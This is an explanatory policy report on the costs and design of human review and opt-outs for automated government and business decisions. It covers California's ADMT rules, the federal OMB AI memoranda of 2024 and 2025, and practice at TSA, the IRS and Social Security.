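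The result depends on the mix of appeals. After the AI tools arrive, the average review prevents about $101 in losses, causes $89 in losses and costs $45 in staff time, so it no longer pays for itself at these stakes. In this example, reviewers' accuracy matters more than their hourly wage. If they reversed only 2 per cent of correct decisions instead of 10, the average loss caused by a review would fall to about $18 and the review would pay for itself again.

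Wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals rarely cause equal losses. A patient whom the state wrongly denies home care may fall and spend weeks in hospital at a cost of $20,000, while an unnecessary award may cost the state $2,000. With those figures, even human sign-off on every refusal is worthwhile, although only one refusal in twenty is wrong. For each refusal, sign-off prevents an average loss of $900, causes $190 of harm and costs $30 to carry out. If both mistakes cost $1,000, the same sign-off would do more harm than good even if it were free.

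An insurer pays for the review and for any treatment it wrongly approves, while the patient bears most of the loss from a wrong denial. The insurer may therefore save money by refusing a review that would be worthwhile once everyone's losses are counted, which is a reason to require reviews by law. Colorado's 2026 law limits this duty to what is "commercially reasonable", and a company could argue that this means considering only its own gains and losses.

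The rule also leaves out the value of being heard and the benefit one review can have for other cases. If one appeal reveals that the software misreads a code for stroke, and 300 other patients have the same code, the agency can correct all their cases for little more than the price of one review.

### What did California expect its rules to cost?

The California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's consumer privacy law, has made the fullest official attempt to price such rights. Its draft rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) were part of a package that also covered cybersecurity audits and risk assessments. In the *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* for the agency, Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) estimated that the package would cost businesses $3.5 billion in its first year, including $835 million for the ADMT rules.

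They reached the second figure by assuming that each business would need a software developer for four to six hours a day over 60 working days. At $91.14 an hour, this comes to $21,874 to $32,810. They did not know how many businesses used the technology, so they averaged three scenarios in which the rules covered 25, 50 or 100 per cent of the 52,326 businesses subject to the privacy law. They assumed that costs in later years would be 15 to 30 per cent of the first year's.

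The estimate thus covers the notices, web forms and links that people would use to opt out, but not the staff who would then decide their cases.

In May 2025 the agency narrowed the rules. Wilson Sonsini's *Key Changes to Upcoming AI, Risk Assessment, and Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025) put the new first-year cost of the package at about $1.2 billion, down 64 per cent. The cost of the ADMT rules alone fell from $834 million to $143 million, according to LAist's *California regulator weakens AI rules*. The agency's chair, Jennifer Urban, described the ADMT rules as "cut to the bone", according to Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025).

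The saving came from no longer requiring most businesses to provide the rights. The new draft applied only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and only when a business uses it for a significant decision about a person. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons* estimated that the ADMT rules would cover 5,233 businesses, or 10 per cent of the total, a share based on the agency's own "knowledge and expertise". Dividing $143 million by 5,233 gives about $27,300 each, the midpoint of the original range, so the agency had not found a cheaper way to provide the rights.

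The agency expected the whole package to cost $4.8 billion over ten years, half its previous estimate, including $448 million for the ADMT rules. The ADMT portion comes to roughly $8,600 a year for each covered business, enough to pay for about 285 half-hour reviews at $30 each. A bank that received 12,000 appeals a year would spend about forty times that amount on staff time alone.

Critics disputed the estimates from both sides. The California Chamber of Commerce commissioned two consultants, Genest and Williams (2024), to respond to the 2024 assessment. In *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, they objected that the assessment omitted the costs of creating and running a non-automated process for each kind of decision, handling requests and answering questions. They also argued that it ignored out-of-state businesses and used wages without health insurance, pensions and other benefits, which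 would add 30 per cent or more. They were right about the missing human process but did not price it either, saying only that all the omitted factors together could easily add billions of dollars.

The California Department of Finance (2024) raised different concerns. It generally accepted the method but questioned the projections for state revenue, investment and jobs. When the agency's board adopted the final rules in July 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce still called the economic analysis "paper-thin".

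Consumer advocates thought the agency had given up too much to save businesses money. LAist reported their concern that an employer could escape the narrower rules by claiming its software only advises a human. The employer would then save the cost of offering an opt-out or appeal, and job applicants would lose their right to one.

The official benefit estimate does not show whether human review is worth its cost. The agency predicted $282 billion of benefits over ten years, all from fewer cybercrimes, and attributed them to the audits and risk assessments. Genest and Williams had already argued that the earlier version of that calculation averaged past growth rates incorrectly and then compounded the result, raising projected losses for 2036 from $9.2 billion to $105.2 billion. Neither they nor the agency put a value on a corrected loan refusal or a restored job offer, so California's figures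 leave out the main benefit of human review as well as its largest cost.

### Staff with nothing to do

A human channel costs money even when nobody uses it, and fallback is the most expensive case. If the software in the example fails for a day, about 4,000 decisions will be waiting. Deciding them by hand would take 2,000 hours, or an eight-hour day for 250 people. No agency could justify keeping 250 trained people idle in case the software fails.

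A fallback can do less than the full system, though. For people who already receive a benefit, the agency can keep paying the previous amount until the software works again. For new applicants, a clerk can record the date of the claim so that nobody loses money through the delay. If 5 per cent of the cases are too urgent to wait, staff need to decide only those 200 cases, which 13 people could do in a day. They can spend the rest of the year on appeals or ordinary casework.

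Businesses have begun to look for more flexible arrangements. Klarna, which offers "buy now, pay later" loans, stopped hiring for more than a year while it developed AI, and claimed its AI assistant did the work of 700 employees. In May 2025 the company began recruiting people for customer service again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the AI approach had led to "lower quality" (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). He said that cost had been too dominant a factor, and that customers should know "there will be always a human if you want" (PYMNTS, *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*). Klarna was testing a system in which remote workers log in when needed, as Uber drivers do, and hoped it would eventually replace its few thousand outsourced agents.

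Klarna kept using automation. *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* (Mousicos, 2025) reports that Siemiatkowski presented the change as a shift in priorities. By early 2026 the company reported that its assistant did the work of more than 850 full-time agents, and Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* describes a plan to use people for VIP service while AI answers the easy questions. If ordinary customers wait longer for a person than VIPs do, this will be an example of what Levesque calls analog privilege.

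The evidence for lower quality is the chief executive's own account, which gives no figures for complaints or wrong answers. Still, the company concluded that some human service was worth paying for, even though it had good reason to advertise its savings. It could lose dissatisfied customers to competitors, an incentive that a benefits agency lacks because claimants cannot go elsewhere. On-demand staff would also be harder to use for reviewing medical evidence than for answering questions about a late payment.

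Automation often saves less than expected. Ivanova reports an IBM survey in which only one in four AI projects delivered the expected return. The survey covered business uses of AI in general, but it is a reason to compare the cost of human review with an agency's actual savings rather than the savings it originally budgeted.

### When appeals outnumber reviewers

The Social Security Administration, which pays federal retirement and disability benefits, runs a large appeals system. People who are refused disability benefits can eventually take their case to an administrative law judge. Most of these disputes don't involve automated decisions, but they show how much time a full hearing takes.

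Judges closed 347,358 cases from October 2025 to July 2026, an average of 1.91 a day for each available judge, according to monthly figures from the Social Security Administration. That is about four hours of a judge's time per case in an eight-hour day, not counting the time of staff who prepare the file and write up the decision. If each of the 12,000 reviews in the example took four hours instead of half an hour, staff time would cost $2.88 million even at $60 an hour, so a right to a full hearing can cost nearly as much as a quick sign-off on every refusal.

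The judges also fell behind. Over those ten months, they and a few senior attorneys closed only 81 cases for every 100 that arrived, and July was the only month in which they closed more than they received. In May, Allsup (2026), a firm that represents claimants, reported the agency's projection that the backlog would grow from about 281,000 to 349,000 by the end of the fiscal year in September. At the judges' average pace, 349,000 cases would take about ten months to close.

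Yet the average processing time for hearings had been falling, from 357 days in the 2024 fiscal year to 285 in 2025 and 266 in the first part of 2026, according to a letter from the Social Security Administration to Senator Collins. Both trends can be true because the average covers only finished cases, so people who join a growing queue do not affect it until the agency decides their cases. An agency that reports only this average can appear to be improving while its backlog grows.

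Automation helped elsewhere in the Social Security Administration. The agency reported that the average wait on its national telephone line fell from 28 minutes in fiscal year 2024 to 5.6 minutes in 2026, with automated systems handling 40 per cent of calls (*Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026*, 2026). But answering routine calls faster does not provide more judges, so an agency that wants automation to pay for human review has to spend the savings on review staff.

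Long queues also harm people who did nothing to cause them. Suppose the agency in the example can review 12,000 cases a year and receives 18,000. After one year, 6,000 people will be waiting, and anyone who appeals then will wait six months. If the same staff also handle new applications, the appeals will delay those as well. Two more reviewers would clear the extra cases for $180,000 a year, or 18 cents for each of the million decisions. Without that money, the agency can take the most urgent appeals first and keep paying existing benefits until it decides each appeal. This protects the people waiting, but the state will pay for some care or benefits that they turn out not to be entitled to.

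### Fraud through the human route

A dishonest applicant will look for the weaker of two checks. Suppose a face scan stops 95 of every 100 impostors and a clerk who examines a driving licence stops 80. Impostors who know this will ask for the clerk, and four times as many will succeed as with the face scan. The agency then has to accept the losses or make the human check slower for the honest people who need it.

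California's regulators considered this problem. Their first draft let a business refuse to let people opt out of technology it used for security, fraud prevention or safety, but they later removed that exception. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025), a business could still protect itself by offering an appeal to a human instead of the opt-out, and by refusing opt-out requests it believed were fraudulent. In the worked example, offering the appeal would also reduce the cost of staff time from $1.5 million to $360,000.

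Letting businesses refuse suspicious requests for human review creates a risk. If software wrongly flags an honest applicant, the business may treat her request for a human as further evidence against her. She then needs a person to review the suspicion itself, as thousands of people did in Michigan. It is better to make the human check as hard to cheat as the automated one, for instance by having the clerk ask for a second document or call a phone number already on file. These steps take longer, so the half-hour estimate may be too low for identity checks.

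### Unequal reviewers

Human decisions can also be less consistent than automated ones. Two applicants with identical files may get different answers because one had a more lenient reviewer, and a confident applicant may do better than a frightened one. The bail judges who overruled a risk score mostly made worse choices than the algorithm. The 2024 federal rules addressed this problem by letting agencies waive the opt-out where a human process would be less fair. Agencies could also waive it where providing a human process would cause them undue hardship.

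An agency can measure how inconsistent its reviewers are if it assigns appeals to them at random. Each reviewer should then receive a similar mix of appeals over several hundred cases. If one reverses 20 per cent of refusals and another 60 per cent, they are applying different standards, and a third person can reread a sample of their files to see who is closer to the rules. The agency can also limit reviewers' discretion, for example by asking them to check whether a patient has had a stroke, which leaves much less room for personal preference than deciding how much help she deserves.

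Software that misreads the code for a stroke treats every stroke patient consistently but wrongly. When someone complains that the software has the facts wrong, consistency is therefore a poor reason to do without human reviewers, though it is a good reason to supervise them.

### Systems with no human version

Some automated systems do work that no person could take over. A card company's software has to approve or block a payment while the customer waits at the till. A retailer's software may adjust thousands of prices a day. Genest and Williams gave pricing and shift scheduling as examples of processes that California's draft rules might cover. Requiring a manual version of every such process would effectively prohibit some of them.

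This is a strong objection to an opt-out, but people can often review the consequences of a decision they could not have made themselves. An employee can unblock the card within minutes, though the customer may already have lost the sale. A manager can change a shift that clashes with a worker's medical appointment without redrawing the timetable by hand.

Rankings are harder to review because one person's position depends on everyone else's. If 5,000 people apply for a post, a recruiter cannot place one applicant fairly without knowing something about the others. But the recruiter can check whether the software missed the applicant's professional licence, correct the record and run the ranking again. This gives the applicant a fair chance under the employer's criteria, but no opportunity to argue that the criteria are wrong.

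Genest and Williams also warned that opt-outs could make the software less reliable for those who stay. If people with disabilities opt out more often than others, the software will have fewer examples of their cases and may serve the remaining disabled applicants worse. Review after the decision largely avoids this, since the software still processes everyone.

### Cheaper designs

An agency can reduce the cost of review by spending reviewers' time where a mistake would do the most harm. If 2,000 of the 12,000 appeals concern the loss of care, housing or income, two hours on each would cost $240,000. A ten-minute check of the remaining 10,000 would cost $100,000, for a total $20,000 lower than giving everyone half an hour. But people with smaller losses would get only a cursory check, and the size of the loss is an imperfect guide to the harm. A $200 cut may leave one family without electricity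 and make little difference to another. If the software that made the original decisions also sorts the appeals, its mistakes may affect which ones get the longer review.

Sampling costs even less. Staff could reread a random 2,000 of the 100,000 refusals for $60,000. If 5 per cent of refusals are wrong, they would find about 100 errors. If the reviewers are accurate, that is enough to estimate the error rate to within about one percentage point, but about 4,900 wrong refusals would remain outside the sample. If 40 of the 100 errors come from the software misreading one code, the agency can search for that code and reopen every affected case. It has no similar way to find a patient whose doctor typed the wrong date, so sampling cannot replace an individual's right to a review.

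Small agencies have too few appeals to keep a specialist busy. One that makes 10,000 decisions a year, with the same rates of refusal and appeal, would receive 120 appeals and need 60 hours of review. Twenty-five such agencies could share one full-time reviewer, who would also have less reason to defend any agency's original decision. The agencies would lose some local knowledge, and a reviewer who handles housing, benefits and licensing cases may miss a detail that a specialist would notice. The reviewer would need access to 25 sets of records, and each agency would still have to enter the new decision in its own system. If the shared service fell behind, applicants to all 25 agencies would have to wait.

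## What were federal agencies required to offer, and what changed in 2025?

From December 2024 to April 2025, federal agencies had to let people opt out of certain AI systems in favour of a human, where practicable. The instruction came from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which carries out the president's policies for running the government. OMB then replaced the instruction with a shorter one that kept human review but dropped the general opt-out.

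President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, told OMB to set minimum practices for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety, including, where appropriate, practices derived from the Blueprint. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) reproduces the order's list, which includes notice that AI is in use and "human consideration and remedies for adverse decisions". The list does not mention an opt-out, so OMB went beyond the order's examples when it adopted one.

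OMB published a draft two days after President Biden's order, received 208 written comments, and issued the final memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, on 28 March 2024. Two statutes, passed in 2020 and 2022, also required OMB to issue such guidance, so it still had to do so after President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

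Much of the wording comes from the Blueprint. Where the Blueprint called for "timely human consideration and remedy by a fallback and escalation system", OMB required timely human consideration and "potential remedy, if appropriate", through the same kind of system. OMB also based the opt-out on the Blueprint's test of what people reasonably expect and what harm they would suffer without an alternative. But the Blueprint applied to any automated system that could meaningfully affect people, while the memorandum's strictest rules applied only to rights-impacting AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on a particular person's or organisation's rights, opportunities or access to critical services.

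### Notice, review and an opt-out

The memorandum bound only federal agencies, so it would not have helped the stroke patient who applied to her state for home care. It could have applied if she were a veteran seeking that care from the federal Department of Veterans Affairs, and the department used software trained on past cases to propose her hours. OMB presumed that AI was rights-impacting if it controlled or significantly influenced access to critical government services, though an agency could rebut this with a documented risk assessment. The department would have had until 1 December 2024 to comply or stop using the software, unless OMB granted an extension of up to a year.

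The department would have had to tell her that the service relied on AI, if feasible before the software acted. She could then have opted out, through a process that had to be convenient, prominent and accessible. If she did, a caseworker would have assessed her without the software.

If she stayed with the software and it led to an award of only eight hours, the department would have had to notify her that AI had contributed to an adverse decision. The notice had to include a clear way to contact the agency and information about any right to appeal. OMB told agencies to meet any existing duty to explain the decision, but did not create a new one. It suggested describing the data behind a decision and the system's design, since it may be technically impossible to explain exactly how a model reached its answer.

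She could then ask for human review. Where practicable, the department had to provide it promptly and without burdening her unnecessarily, and it could use its existing appeals process to do so. If the law or practical obstacles ruled out an appeal, the department had to arrange another form of human oversight.

These duties depended on one another. The veteran needed the first notice to know there was anything to opt out of. If she did not get the second, she might appeal her award without suspecting that software had misread her records.

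OMB was less specific about when a human had to sign off before a decision was made. Each agency had to identify the decisions in which its AI could not act without additional human oversight, but OMB did not list any. Agencies also had to train the people who used the AI, including on automation bias.

### When could an agency refuse an opt-out?

An agency had to offer an opt-out only "where practicable" and consistent with the law and other government-wide guidance. OMB did not define "practicable". This was the easiest limit for an agency to use, because it could find an opt-out impracticable without a waiver, and OMB did not require it to publish a summary of that finding, as it did for waivers.

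OMB also exempted AI used solely to prevent, detect or investigate fraud or cybersecurity incidents, or to conduct a criminal investigation. The exemption would therefore not cover a program that scored benefit claims for both eligibility and fraud. Other federal guidance could still require an opt-out from some anti-fraud tools, such as identity checks that use a person's face or fingerprints. The exemption left the other duties in place, so a person whose claim AI had flagged as fraudulent was still due a notice and, where practicable, a human review.

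An agency could also waive the opt-out. Under the general rule for waivers, the agency's chief AI officer, a senior official responsible for its use of AI, had to find in writing that a requirement would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". OMB added two easier grounds for the opt-out alone:

- The officer could demonstrate that a human alternative would make the service less fair, for example by producing worse results for a racial group.
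- The opt-out would impose undue hardship on the agency.

To use the fairness ground, an agency would need evidence about its own staff's decisions, which it might never have collected. Hardship depends on the agency's size and budget. The agency in the earlier costing example, which used to spend $30 million a year on human decisions, could hardly call a $2 million opt-out an undue hardship, but an office with three caseworkers might be able to.

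### Three versions of the text

The protections changed between the draft and the final memorandum, and again in April 2025, when OMB issued M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*.

| | Draft, November 2023 | M-24-10, March 2024 | M-25-21, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to people adversely affected | Where practicable, if AI meaningfully influenced the decision | If use of AI resulted in an adverse decision | No separate duty |
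| Human review | Required | Required where practicable | Required when appropriate |
| Opt-out | Where practicable; mandatory if people reasonably expected an alternative or would be harmed without one | Where practicable, with exemptions for fraud, cybersecurity and criminal investigation | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Grounds for waiving the opt-out | General grounds | General grounds, unfairness or undue hardship | No general opt-out to waive |
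| Deadline for agencies | 1 August 2024 | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

The most important change to OMB's draft concerned the opt-out. Under the draft, an opt-out "must exist" where people reasonably expected an alternative, or where the lack of an alternative would meaningfully limit access or cause unwarranted harm. In the final text, an opt-out was "especially critical" in those cases. An agency could read this as advice about priorities and decline to offer an opt-out that people expected if providing it was impracticable.

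OMB made the duty to notify stricter by removing the words "where practicable", so an agency could no longer avoid sending notices because they were inconvenient. But it also loosened the duty. The draft required notice when AI influenced a decision, while the final version required it only when the decision resulted from the AI. If software marks the veteran's application as low priority and an official who has seen the mark refuses the application, the AI has influenced the decision, but the official could deny that the refusal resulted from it.

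OMB gave its reasons in a response to the public comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). It presented the changes to the opt-out as "greater clarity", although they added an exemption for fraud and criminal investigation that was not in the draft. It considered a single form of notice impractical because government decisions vary so much. It also said that agencies could build on their existing appeals, such as the statutory appeals open to people refused benefits.

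Some commenters had wanted OMB to require less. Stanford RegLab (2024), a university research group, warned that special "AI appeals" could overwhelm a system, and gave the Postal Service as an extreme example of an organisation that could not offer individuals an opt-out. It wanted OMB to separate AI that makes determinations from AI built into routine work, such as software that turns scanned pages into text. OMB partly addressed this concern in the final memorandum by narrowing the draft's coverage from AI that was "a basis" for a decision to AI that was "a principal basis".

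### What did the 2025 memorandum remove?

M-25-21 merged rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one category, high-impact AI, with one list of minimum practices. The list includes testing, an impact assessment, monitoring, training, human oversight, appeals and public feedback. It does not require agencies to notify people who are adversely affected, and it drops the earlier duty to tell people that a service they are using relies on AI. Agencies still had to publish an annual inventory of their AI uses, but a veteran applying for home care is unlikely to check it first.

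Other laws still require agencies to notify people of many adverse decisions, so the veteran would probably receive a letter about her eight hours, but it would not have to mention AI. She might then argue about how much help she needs, when the quickest remedy would be to ask someone to check how the software had read her stroke code.

In 2025, OMB kept human review in a separate clause. It required agencies to offer people harmed by a decision made with AI a prompt human review and an opportunity to appeal, but only "when appropriate". As before, agencies could adapt an existing appeals process and had to avoid burdening the person. The new clause is broader in one respect, because it applies to all high-impact AI, while the 2024 requirement applied only to rights-impacting AI. People affected by a decision that concerned only safety therefore gained a claim to review.

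However, "when appropriate" is a weaker qualifier than "where practicable" because it depends on whether the agency thinks it should provide a review rather than whether it can. An agency with plenty of staff could not easily call a review impracticable, but it might call one inappropriate because the sum at stake was small. OMB also dropped the requirement that agencies arrange other human oversight when they could not offer an appeal, though it kept a general duty of suitable oversight.

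The opt-out remains only for pilots, which are trials of limited scale and duration. A pilot is exempt from the minimum practices if the chief AI officer certifies it, the agency tracks it centrally, and the agency applies the practices where practicable. When possible, people must also be able to opt into and out of the pilot, with enough notice to make an informed choice. If the veteran's department tested its software on 500 applicants, she might be able to decline. Once the department adopted the software for everyone, M-25-21 would no longer entitle her to that choice, although the software would affect far more people. The opt-out may be limited to pilots because a trial is an experiment on people and needs their agreement, but even a well-tested system can have no way to serve someone who cannot use it.

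OMB made smaller cuts to the rules on human oversight. Agencies no longer had to identify which decisions required additional human involvement, but they still had to provide oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases". They also still had to train staff to interpret AI output, though OMB removed the reference to automation bias. This cut may matter less than the loss of notice, because agencies could still cover automation bias in training and the evidence that such training works is limited.

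### A move away from individual rights?

Friedler and Selbst were struck mainly by how much the Trump administration had kept. Agencies still had to have a chief AI officer, report their uses of AI, follow minimum practices and stop using high-impact AI that did not comply, and the definition of AI was the same. The two large changes Friedler and Selbst identified were less attention to bias and equity and a move towards risk regulation, in which an agency manages a system's overall dangers instead of giving each affected person a claim against it. They read the removal of notice and the opt-out as a shift away from "any individualized right or redress component".

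The word "any" is too strong, because the individual right to ask for review remained. Their reading is more accurate on notice and the opt-out. An agency can test and monitor its software, and find that 95 per cent of its awards are correct, without telling a veteran that AI was involved in hers.

The new memorandum has about 9,700 words, compared with 14,700 in the old one, and some cuts may have only removed repetition without changing policy. That cannot explain the loss of the opt-out, because the new memorandum doesn't provide one anywhere outside pilots.

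Friedler helped write the Blueprint while working at the White House and contributed to the 2024 memorandum. This makes the article unusually authoritative on the two documents' shared origins, but Friedler also has an interest in showing that the work had a lasting influence. Readers can check the textual comparison using the side-by-side quotations.

OMB argued for the shorter text on grounds of speed and clarity. It wanted only the requirements needed for trustworthy use, written so that agencies could understand and carry them out, with safeguards proportionate to the risk. With a single category, an agency does not have to decide whether a medical tool affects rights, safety or both. If money is short, there is also a reasonable case for keeping review and dropping the opt-out, which usually costs more.

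This argument is less convincing for notice. Adding a sentence about AI to a letter the agency already sends takes little effort, and it makes the remaining right of review more useful. The 2024 text already excused agencies from offering opt-outs that were impracticable or caused undue hardship, so removing the opt-out requirement mattered most where neither exception applied. In March 2025, a coalition led by the ACLU (2025) had urged OMB to keep the earlier transparency provisions, citing AI policies from Trump's first term.

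### Systems that only follow written rules

Neither memorandum covers software "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". Both therefore leave out many of the systems that first prompted demands for a human alternative, including programs like Michigan's, which largely applied rules that people had written.

The exclusion depends on how the software's rules were made, not on how simple they are. Suppose the home-care program gives three points for a stroke and two for a recent fall, and awards hours based on the total. If an analyst used machine learning to derive those points from past cases, the program counts as AI, because OMB said that no system is too simple to qualify. If a committee chose the same points in a meeting, the program is exempt. Both versions would give the veteran the same eight hours and could misread the same medical code, but the memorandum's protections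 would apply only to the first.

Commenters had asked OMB to include all automated decision systems. OMB replied that such systems do not always rely on AI, and that it had used the definition of AI in the statute that directed it to write the guidance. Written rules are also arguably easier to inspect and challenge than a learned model, but only for people who can find out what the rules are, which the people accused of fraud in Michigan could not do.

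Many systems combine AI with a fixed formula. If AI summarizes the medical notes and a formula converts the summary into hours, the memoranda apply to the AI component but not to the whole system. The veteran's protection would then depend on whether the summary was a principal basis for the award, which would be hard for an outsider to establish.

### Officials who waive their own agency's duties

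Under both memoranda, an agency's chief AI officer grants its waivers. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days but does not need OMB's approval. The officer is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency, and the 2025 memorandum describes the role as a "champion" of the agency's AI goals. An officer who has promised faster decisions therefore has a reason to find that a safeguard impedes the agency's work.

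Commenters on the draft had proposed setting time limits on waivers or abolishing them. OMB instead required the chief AI officer to certify each year that a waiver was still valid, and the agency to publish a summary of each waiver with its justification. The 2025 memorandum kept both rules and still barred the officer from delegating waiver decisions. But it loosened the rules for another exemption from the safeguards, which applies when an agency finds that a system on the presumed high-impact list is not high-impact. In 2024 the chief AI officer had to make that finding personally, after a risk assessment, and report it to OMB. From 2025 another official could make it by notifying the chief AI officer in writing, though the agency still had to publish a summary.

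The argument for leaving these decisions to agencies is that they know their own work. Federal agencies reported more than 2,000 uses of AI in 2024, and Friedler and Selbst point out that OMB's one technical office could not have supervised them all. They also found that agencies applied the rules very differently. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 145 uses that affected rights or safety and obtained extensions for almost all of them, but assessed the rest thoroughly. The Department of Justice reported 140 such uses and took no extensions. It wrote "None" whenever it had to describe the main risks of a system already in use, even for biometric tools and gunshot detectors with well-known problems.

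Extensions could last until December 2025, but OMB withdrew the 2024 memorandum in April of that year, so some systems may never have had to meet the full opt-out requirement.

### Can a member of the public enforce the rules?

No member of the public can enforce either memorandum in court. OMB wrote in 2024 that its memorandum "does not create rights or obligations for the public", and it repeated the sentence in 2025. If the department had refused the veteran an opt-out in January 2025, she could have complained, but she could have won a lawsuit only under another law, such as a statute giving her an appeal or the constitutional guarantee of due process.

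Those laws apply whatever the memoranda contain. Some commenters feared that an agency might waive OMB's notice requirement and then claim that it no longer had to give the notice due process requires. OMB answered that its practices supplement existing legal requirements and do not replace them. The 2025 cuts therefore did not remove any notice or hearing that a statute or the Constitution guarantees.

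Enforcement therefore fell to the executive branch. Agencies had to stop using AI that did not meet the minimum practices, but each agency judged its own compliance. Commenters had asked OMB to make budget approvals depend on compliance, and OMB declined to commit to that penalty in advance. The 2025 memorandum gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to document that they had adopted its practices, and OMB could ask to see the results. The underlying statutes require periodic updates to the guidance but do not require an opt-out, so OMB could restore the opt-out, or weaken the appeal further, without a vote in Congress.

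## How have federal opt-outs and human reviews worked in practice?

Federal agencies judge their own compliance with OMB's memoranda, so the best evidence comes from individual programmes. At airports, the IRS, Social Security and Medicare, a human alternative or review has usually been available, but people often did not know about it or had to wait a long time for it.

### Face scans at airport checkpoints

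The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, photographs travellers at many checkpoints and uses software to compare each photo with the one on the traveller's identity document. When the White House announced M-24-10 in March 2024, it promised that travellers could refuse the scan without delay and without losing their place in line. A traveller refuses by telling the officer before the camera takes the picture, and the officer then compares the traveller's face with the document by eye. This alternative requires little extra staffing because the officer is already at the desk.

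OMB dropped the general opt-out in 2025, but TSA kept the opt-out for face scans as its own policy. *You don't have to let TSA scan your face* (Miller, 2026) reported on 29 November that travellers could still decline, almost certainly without major repercussions.

Many travellers may not know they can opt out. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, collected 420 "scorecards" from domestic travellers at 91 airports between March 2024 and June 2025. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Dr Joy Buolamwini and AJL Release Report on TSA’s Facial Recognition Technology*, 99 per cent of them received no spoken notice that they could opt out, and half did not report seeing a sign. Of those who opted out, 67 per cent reported verbal abuse, public shaming or what they perceived as extra scrutiny. Biometric Update reported that the League wants TSA to halt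 the scans while the public debates them.

The respondents were not a random sample. The Algorithmic Justice League's *Comply to Fly?* explains that the group told travellers about the opt-out, asked them to submit a scorecard and promoted the campaign on social media. People who had a bad experience had more reason to respond, so the 67 per cent figure probably overstates how often officers treat people badly. This bias is less likely to explain the findings on notice, because travellers who had heard about the opt-out from the campaign were presumably more likely than others to look for a sign, yet half did not report one.

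The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog that reviews counter-terrorism programmes, raised similar concerns about notice when it released the findings of a six-year inquiry in May 2025. Its staff concluded that TSA's facial recognition scans should be voluntary and that the agency should be more open about them, better protect passengers' data and do more to ensure accurate results, according to The Record's *US surveillance watchdog says expanded use of facial recognition at airports*. By then the board could not take on new projects. The Trump administration had fired its three Democratic members in January, which left one Republican and no quorum, as HuffPost's *Why You Can (And Should) Opt Out Of TSA Facial Recognition* reported.

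TSA does not regularly publish how many travellers decline the scan or how much longer they wait than everyone else. Outsiders would need both figures to test the promise of no delay.

In September 2026, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, published a summary of an audit of the technology. *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial* (Cope and Ladun, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, quotes its finding of a "significant weakness" in protecting passengers' privacy. The finding gives passengers another reason to care about the opt-out, but the details are classified, so they cannot judge how serious the weakness is.

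TSA is also expanding face recognition, and in 2025 it planned to bring the technology to 430 airports. A separate service, Touchless ID, was due at 65 airports by spring 2026, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *TSA adding Touchless ID to speed up airport security lines*. Travellers have to opt in, and they need a profile with a participating airline, membership of the TSA PreCheck fast lane and a passport on file. Because travellers aren't enrolled by default, the service largely avoids the problem of notice.

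*TSA, CBP expand biometric and digital ID programs for air travel* (Liang, 2026) describes new biometric gates. If a gate replaces the officer at the desk, a traveller who declines will have to find a staffed lane, and TSA will find it harder to keep her place in line. Congress has not written the opt-out into law. Senators from both parties introduced a bill on airport face scans in May 2025, but by August 2026 Congress had not passed a law pausing the programme, according to The BL:UF's *TSA's Face Scan Is Optional* (2026).

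### Proving identity to the tax agency

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) added a human alternative only after a public dispute. In November 2021, it announced that people would soon need an account with ID.me, a private identity company, to see their tax records online. To create an account, they normally had to submit a selfie, which software compared with their identity document. ID.me had said it made only this comparison, but in January 2022 its chief executive acknowledged that the company also searched a database of other faces for signs of fraud.

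After members of Congress from both parties objected, the IRS said in February 2022 that it would move away from face recognition. Two weeks later it offered taxpayers a live video interview instead. An ID.me employee checks the taxpayer's documents on the call and collects no biometric data. This is a true opt-out because the taxpayer chooses it before any scan and gets the same account. It still requires a camera and an internet connection, so it helps people who object to face recognition more than people who have no suitable device.

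The interview is only useful if an employee answers promptly. ID.me had already struggled to answer promptly when states used it to check unemployment claims. A House investigation found that at one point in 2021, applicants in 14 states waited more than four hours on average for a video call. Those figures come from the height of the pandemic, so they do not show how long taxpayers wait now.

In June 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the IRS could not show that it had measurable goals for its identity checks. ID.me sent the agency performance data, but the IRS had not independently decided what results it wanted. Without a target for how long people wait for an interview, the IRS cannot easily tell whether the interview is a convenient alternative or a deterrent.

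### Reaching a person at Social Security

People who cannot use a website have long relied mainly on the telephone to reach a person at the Social Security Administration. In March 2025 the agency announced that anyone who could not prove their identity online would have to visit an office to claim benefits or change their bank details, which it argued would prevent fraud. After protests it exempted some claims, and in April it agreed to accept all benefit claims by phone. Software would check these claims for signs of fraud, and only callers it flagged would have to visit an office.

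In May 2025, the news site Nextgov/FCW reported early results of these checks from an internal document. The agency had found two very likely fraudulent claims among more than 110,000 made by phone, while the checks had slowed the processing of retirement claims by 25 per cent. The checks may also have deterred some fraud, which these figures would not measure. Even so, two cases in 110,000 is weak support for ending phone claims for everyone, when a wasted journey to an office is hardest for people who are old or disabled.

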